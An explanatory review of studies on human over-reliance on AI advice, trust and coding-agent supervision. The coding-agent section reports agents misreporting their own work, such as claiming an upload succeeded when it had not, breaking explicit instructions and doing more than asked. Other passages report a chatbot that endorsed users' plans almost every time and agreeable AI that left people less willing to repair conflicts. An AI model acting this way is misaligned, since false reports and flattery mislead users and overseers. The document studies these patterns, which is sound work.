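One solution is to ask people for their own answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does this, then looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. One of its measures is how often people kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong. Suppose 100 people receive wrong advice, and 60 of them had already chosen the same wrong answer. If 10 of the other 40 switch to it, 70 people agree with the advice, but it misled only 10 of the 40 it could have misled, or 25 per cent.

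### Explanations and sources

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations gave participants more to check, but made them agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right, and feel more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised participants' mean confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who said they would want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the error, fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

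Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent when it did not. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so those questions may have differed in other ways, but Chen and colleagues found a larger gap with more such replies.

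Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of the time for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5 per cent for those who had none. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). They may already have been more careful, so these figures may overstate the effect of the links.

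Of those who opened a source, 63 per cent still ended up with Theta's wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would presumably help less, and might do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is. The experiment also made checking unusually easy, with three links directly below a single short reply. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that few people inspect the evidence behind a source while working on a task.

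### Expressions of uncertainty

Hedging makes people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it improves their decisions only if the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Liu and colleagues point out that models are often poorly calibrated, meaning their expressed confidence does not match how often they are right. Models can also sound too sure, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people follow such models too readily in more than one language.

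Leaving out confident words may not be enough to prevent this. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which people watched a decision-maker and estimated how confident it was. In most of them, the decision-maker had to pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants believed they were watching either another person or a machine. They judged the machine to be more confident, even though the researchers had matched the two for accuracy and speed.

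The same thing happened with general knowledge questions, but the difference was smaller when the task was recognising emotions. Changing what participants believed about the machine's ability changed how confident it seemed. If this also applies to chatbots, "The Lyon office opened in 2016" will sound more certain from a chatbot than from Tom, who is known to be forgetful. However, these experiments used robots and simple algorithms, and each had between 52 and 113 participants.

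A system can also explain why it is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* contrasts the usual explanation, which argues for a verdict such as "true" or "false", with one that describes how the evidence bears on the model's uncertainty. The second kind could direct readers to the weak point in an answer, such as two sources that disagree, whereas "I'm not sure" alone only warns them to be careful.

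### Thinking first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The best-known experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, found that it can reduce over-reliance, though the experiment predates today's chatbots. But Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that cognitive forcing takes more effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

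The study's own recordings fit the idea that thinking first helps. People who relied little on the planted errors tended to read the task closely before turning to the model. One described already having "a rough outline in my mind". Another asked the model about conditions on the Moon and how each item might be used, then ranked the items alone. People who relied heavily on the model were more likely to ask for the finished ranking and copy it. In the travel task, they pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the more careful participants pasted one to three and sometimes edited them.

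Nobody had told these participants how to work, so the careful ones may have been more interested or better informed. People also sometimes give up an answer they already have. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, participants gave their own answer first and still switched in most disagreements. The quiz had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first made any difference.

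### The same advice from a person or an AI

People also follow wrong advice from each other, so over-reliance on a chatbot is easier to interpret when there is a human adviser for comparison. Researchers have long disagreed about which source people favour. Some experiments found "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's, while others found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for the machine's advice. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure, since people's stated opinion of a source can differ from how much they follow its advice.

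*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared a philosopher's answers to 20 readers' moral dilemmas in a *New York Times* column with answers GPT-4 wrote in a similar style. The study divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose a human expert over an AI as the adviser 72.6 per cent of the time. The second group read both answers, labelled with their sources, and preferred the philosopher's 53.2 per cent of the time. The third group read the same answers without knowing who wrote them and preferred the philosopher's 46.3 per cent of the time.

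The cleanest comparison is between the groups that read the answers, where the label shifted choices towards the philosopher by about seven percentage points. The larger drop, from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent, is harder to interpret because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would want advice from, and the second said which piece of advice was more useful. A person can want to talk to a human about a moral problem and still think the AI wrote the better answer.

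The style of advice can matter more than its stated source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 Americans advice on money problems in three styles: the neutral, analytical prose of an AI assistant, the structured prose of a financial planner and the chatty tone of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw the correct source, some a false one and some none.

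Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, and on eight of ten even without a label. The differences on the nine measures were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Adding the correct label changed the ratings little. A false label changed them more, at least for advice in the AI style. People rated the overall quality of that advice almost half a standard deviation higher with the planner's label than with no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) likewise found that an expert label made financial advice seem better informed.

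The researchers created the AI's writing style themselves, and a real chatbot can write like a financial planner when asked. Participants also made no financial decisions. When participants thought an AI had written the advice, they most clearly noticed differences in how readable and how misleading it seemed, which suggests that honest labels could be useful. Kapadia and colleagues think an AI label may make people read more critically, while an expert label encourages them to defer, but they say this pattern needs further testing.

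The label seems to matter less when researchers measure what people do with identical advice. Before the 2024 Olympics, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, asked 273 people in Germany to estimate each team's chance of winning in football, handball or field hockey. For some estimates, participants also saw a forecast that the researchers had made up and labelled as coming from either an expert or an AI. The researchers set each forecast a little above or below a realistic figure, and the high and low versions differed by about 15 percentage points on average.

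People who saw the higher forecast gave estimates 4.75 points higher on average than people who saw the lower one, about a third of the gap between the two forecasts. The effect was 1.3 points larger for forecasts labelled as AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants were a tenth of a point more confident, on a six-point scale, after seeing an AI forecast. When asked which had helped them most, 29 per cent named the expert, 17 per cent the AI, and 51 per cent said neither. The forecasts still moved the estimates of those who said neither by 2.7 points.

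Unlike a forecast, which is a single number, a chatbot can argue its case and respond to objections, so Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared live conversations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant or decide alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

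Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each. It also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers. But the mean donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be chance. The evidence that there was no effect was only weak to moderate.

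The AI's advice may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with what people already intended. The AI endorsed their plans in 87 per cent of conversations and almost never challenged them, while human advisers endorsed plans in 47 per cent. When the AI suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, with no participant involved, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted its advice to the participants.

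## How do these habits change with experience, and do they carry over to people?

Most people in the advice experiments met their adviser once, but Dana uses the same chatbot every week. Dana might check it less as it proves reliable, or more after it misses an error.

Some of the best records of how these habits change come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

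More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions of experience did so in 5 per cent of turns, and the most experienced did so in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work to when it stops.

### From approving each step to stepping in

These two trends are compatible if users are changing how they supervise. Suppose Dana has an agent correct the Lyon date throughout the company website. At first Dana approves each edit before the agent makes it, so she can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. After a few months she lets the agent run, watches the list of changed pages, and stops it when the Porto page appears there by mistake. Dana now approves fewer actions and interrupts more, but she may be catching the same number of mistakes.

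Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. It can't show this because the data don't include which turns Claude was getting wrong. If Claude makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 turns, a user who interrupts nine turns may have caught nine mistakes or none.

Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than to correct it. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason, it found that in 32 per cent the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

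Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings lead beginners to approve each step. Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent or trusted it too little to continue would have dropped out long before then.

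Better models, however, can reduce how often people intervene. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Software is easier to supervise than most work, since a programmer can run the result and see whether it fails. Anthropic expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

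### What developers object to

Independent researchers have found that users correct a coding agent far more often after it finishes than while it is working. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5 per cent of turns, but after roughly 46 per cent of prompts they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users in the WildChat and Bing logs corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of messages. The gap is partly due to definitions, because *SWE-chat* counts a report that a test still fails as pushback.

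The two sets of Claude Code data differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their volunteers were early adopters working in public, so neither figure necessarily holds for programmers in general.

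Frequent objections don't guarantee careful supervision. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all of the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a user can object to every visible fault and still miss a weakness that doesn't stop the program from working.

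In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used a model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a problem. An episode could involve more than one kind of problem.

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
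| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10% |

In the third kind, the agent might report that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. A developer who believes the report won't correct it, so the logs won't capture the false reports that developers believed.

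Only 9 per cent of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3 per cent it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had objected to it, so the figures leave out any mistake the agent fixed before then. They therefore don't show that agents rarely notice their own mistakes.

They also found that trouble tended to continue into the next session on the same project. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session also had one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after a session without one. Starting a new session can clear away a confused conversation, but it won't make a difficult project easier or unclear instructions clearer.

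The rate of problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the problems. The rate could have fallen because agents improved or because developers learned to give clearer instructions. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared months without following individual developers.

### Approving without looking

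Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without looking closely, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. If experienced users were replacing approval with watchful monitoring, the developers who gave agents the most freedom should have been taking other precautions.

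Overall, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or other outside tools, and 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to approve some kind of action this way (61 against 67 per cent). Someone can therefore read every line of code an agent writes but pay little attention to a command that deletes a database, since the command may leave no trace in the code.

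Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Fifty-seven per cent of the developers said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, most often because it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Fewer (34 per cent) stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. These are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show whether anyone became more or less careful over time.

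### Knowing the subject

Experience with a tool is different from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate how well people in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions understood the task. On this measure, an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on the rules a bookkeeping program must follow, and a senior engineer can be a beginner in a new programming language.

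The difference was clearest when something went wrong. In sessions with an error, a failed test or a complaint, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Experts recovered and reached a success confirmed in the log, for example by a passing test, in 15 per cent of these sessions, compared with 4 per cent for novices. These figures are adjusted for the kind and estimated value of the work.

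How Claude rated expertise may explain part of this result. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A person whose session goes well has more chance to look like the one in charge, so success may have raised the expertise rating, just as expertise may have contributed to success.

Interviews support the idea that subject knowledge matters, though they come from the same company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reported on 129 people who had registered for one of its courses on using AI. Among the 62 who named something that made checking difficult, the most common answer was a lack of expertise. The researchers had expected it to be time pressure. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

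Fifty-one per cent described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test, another person or a second AI. Most of these checks would not appear in the chat logs behind Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, although the interviews can't show how common they are among ordinary users.

The sample was very unusual. Participants had signed up for a course on the careful use of AI, then volunteered for an unpaid interview, which only 94 finished. About two thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, and a similar share had at least six months' experience. A Claude-powered interviewer asked the questions. People taking such a course have an obvious reason to describe themselves as careful.

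In half of 18 substantial accounts of missing an error by Claude, people said the experience had changed how they worked. Some began asking Claude to quote its source before giving a recommendation. Others had several agents check different parts of a task, or added an approval step at each stage instead of reviewing everything at the end. Adding approval steps is the opposite of the trend among Claude Code users, who approved fewer individual steps as they gained experience. Discovering a missed error may lead people to supervise more closely again, but this evidence comes from about nine people recalling their own mistakes, and dramatic failures are easier to remember.

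### Growing trust without feedback

People can warm to a chatbot over time without learning whether it is right. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the same participants used a chatbot over repeated sessions. They rated it as increasingly competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. This happened in every version of the experiment, whether or not the chatbot was personalised, so familiarity alone may explain it. It would be a problem if people stopped checking the chatbot's answers because it seemed more competent.

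Jones, Wong and colleagues controlled the AI adviser's accuracy in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and on this one the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

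Only half of the students found out the correct answer after each question. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows the share who gave up their correct answer on the last question.

| Form of advice, and earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
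| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount the bad adviser. Without feedback, the AI that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right (48 per cent against 38, a gap that could be chance). Yet on earlier questions without feedback, where the AI disagreed with them, students accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. They rejected many bad arguments without concluding that the adviser was bad.

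When feedback showed students that an AI had a perfect record, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of after the AI disagreed. It is sensible to learn that a chatbot is usually correct, but this makes people more likely to accept its occasional errors. After a year of accurate dates, Dana could be less likely to question a wrong one.

The experiment used only five questions to represent a working relationship, and it had the AI argue for an assigned answer, which ordinary chatbots don't usually do. Feedback is also irregular outside the laboratory. A programmer sees a test fail within seconds, while someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out that it was wrong for twenty years.

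### After an error by an AI or a person

Psychologists have often suggested that people forgive other people's errors more readily than a machine's. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, review research in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. One proposed reason is that people expect machines to be perfect. Someone might blame a colleague's wrong date on a bad morning but take the same error from a chatbot as a sign that the whole system is faulty.

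A second experiment followed 294 people's trust in an AI financial adviser over three rounds. A single error reduced trust substantially, accounting for about 14 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. An explanation afterwards helped trust recover, and some evidence suggested that trust rose above its starting point. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

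A rise in trust is welcome only if the adviser has improved. An explanation can tell users where a system is likely to fail, but it can also reassure them without any improvement in the system. Han and Ko compared human and algorithmic advisers in a separate experiment with 189 people, who initially favoured the algorithm. Their design therefore does not directly measure whether people would have lost less trust in a human adviser who made the same error.

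Jones and colleagues came closer to that comparison in another experiment, with 263 decision-makers and an adviser that was either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone got feedback. When GPT-5 had been right only half the time, its success rate in changing people's answers fell from 74 per cent on the first question to 55 per cent on the last. The rate for human advisers with the same record went from 50 to 45 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

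The AI lost more trust, but it had also started with more. Even with a mixed record, it persuaded people about as often as human advisers who had been right every time (51 per cent). The experiment can't show that people hold machines to a stricter standard, because the advisers also wrote differently. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. Human advisers often gave false reasons for true answers, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, and people give an adviser little credit for being right when the explanation is obviously wrong.

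People's feelings about an error needn't match its effect on their trust. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were minor or severe. Dana could be more annoyed with Tom than with the chatbot for getting the Lyon date wrong, but still ask him about the next office and never rely on the chatbot for dates again.

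Trust also does not follow one standard path of collapse and recovery. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated AI recommendations on 21 invented cases. Their trust declined over the series with one set of cases and stayed fairly steady with another. They trusted wrong recommendations less even before learning that they were wrong, which suggests that professional knowledge can partly replace feedback.

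The timing of an error may also matter, but *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found few studies of this, with conflicting results. It also raises the possibility of "AI error blindness", in which people see so many mistakes that they stop noticing them. That would be a different adaptation from learning which answers to check, and only longer studies could distinguish the two.

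### Taking the habits back to people

A habit carries over to people only if practice with a chatbot changes how someone treats them. For example, Dana might spend a year typing "Wrong, it's 2018" to a chatbot and, as a result, start speaking to Tom that way. Studies that find people blunter with chatbots than with colleagues don't show this kind of change. If anything, they suggest that people have two ways of speaking and choose between them.

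The children who raised their pitch for Alexa showed the same flexibility, at least during a single visit. But parents who worry about voice assistants tend to worry about manners, and recordings of pitch and speed in a scripted task can't rule out that a child who orders Alexa around will become more demanding at home.

Effects on vocabulary, too, have been measured only during the chat. Users pick up some of ChatGPT's wording, but neither Blevins nor the study of GPT-4o conversations tested whether they keep using it in later conversations with people. A good test would assign some people to use a chatbot and others to go without one, then compare how both groups speak to colleagues. Counting chatbot-like phrases in their emails would be misleading, because the chatbot would have written some of the emails.

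In the experiments published in *Science*, agreeable AI left people less willing to repair their conflicts with others, so talking to a machine affected how they meant to treat somebody else. But willingness is an intention, and a person who refuses to apologise one day may do it the next. The effect also need not involve any habit of speech, since a chatbot that takes the user's side can change their view of who was at fault in a single conversation.

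The idea that correcting machines makes people ruder to each other is speculation on this evidence. It would be more plausible if people applied the same social rules to machines and to each other, because breaking the rules with one might then weaken them with the other. But the politeness experiment failed to replicate, so it is less certain that people do apply the same rules. Most of what restrains Dana with Tom also remains in place after a day with the chatbot.

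Users can also treat a person like a chatbot simply because they don't know a person is typing. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 53 per cent of the participants who had a human adviser thought it was an AI. The researchers measured persuasion rather than courtesy. But in the service chat shared by a bot and human agents, customers who didn't know about the humans wrote shorter messages, and some of those messages may have reached a human agent.
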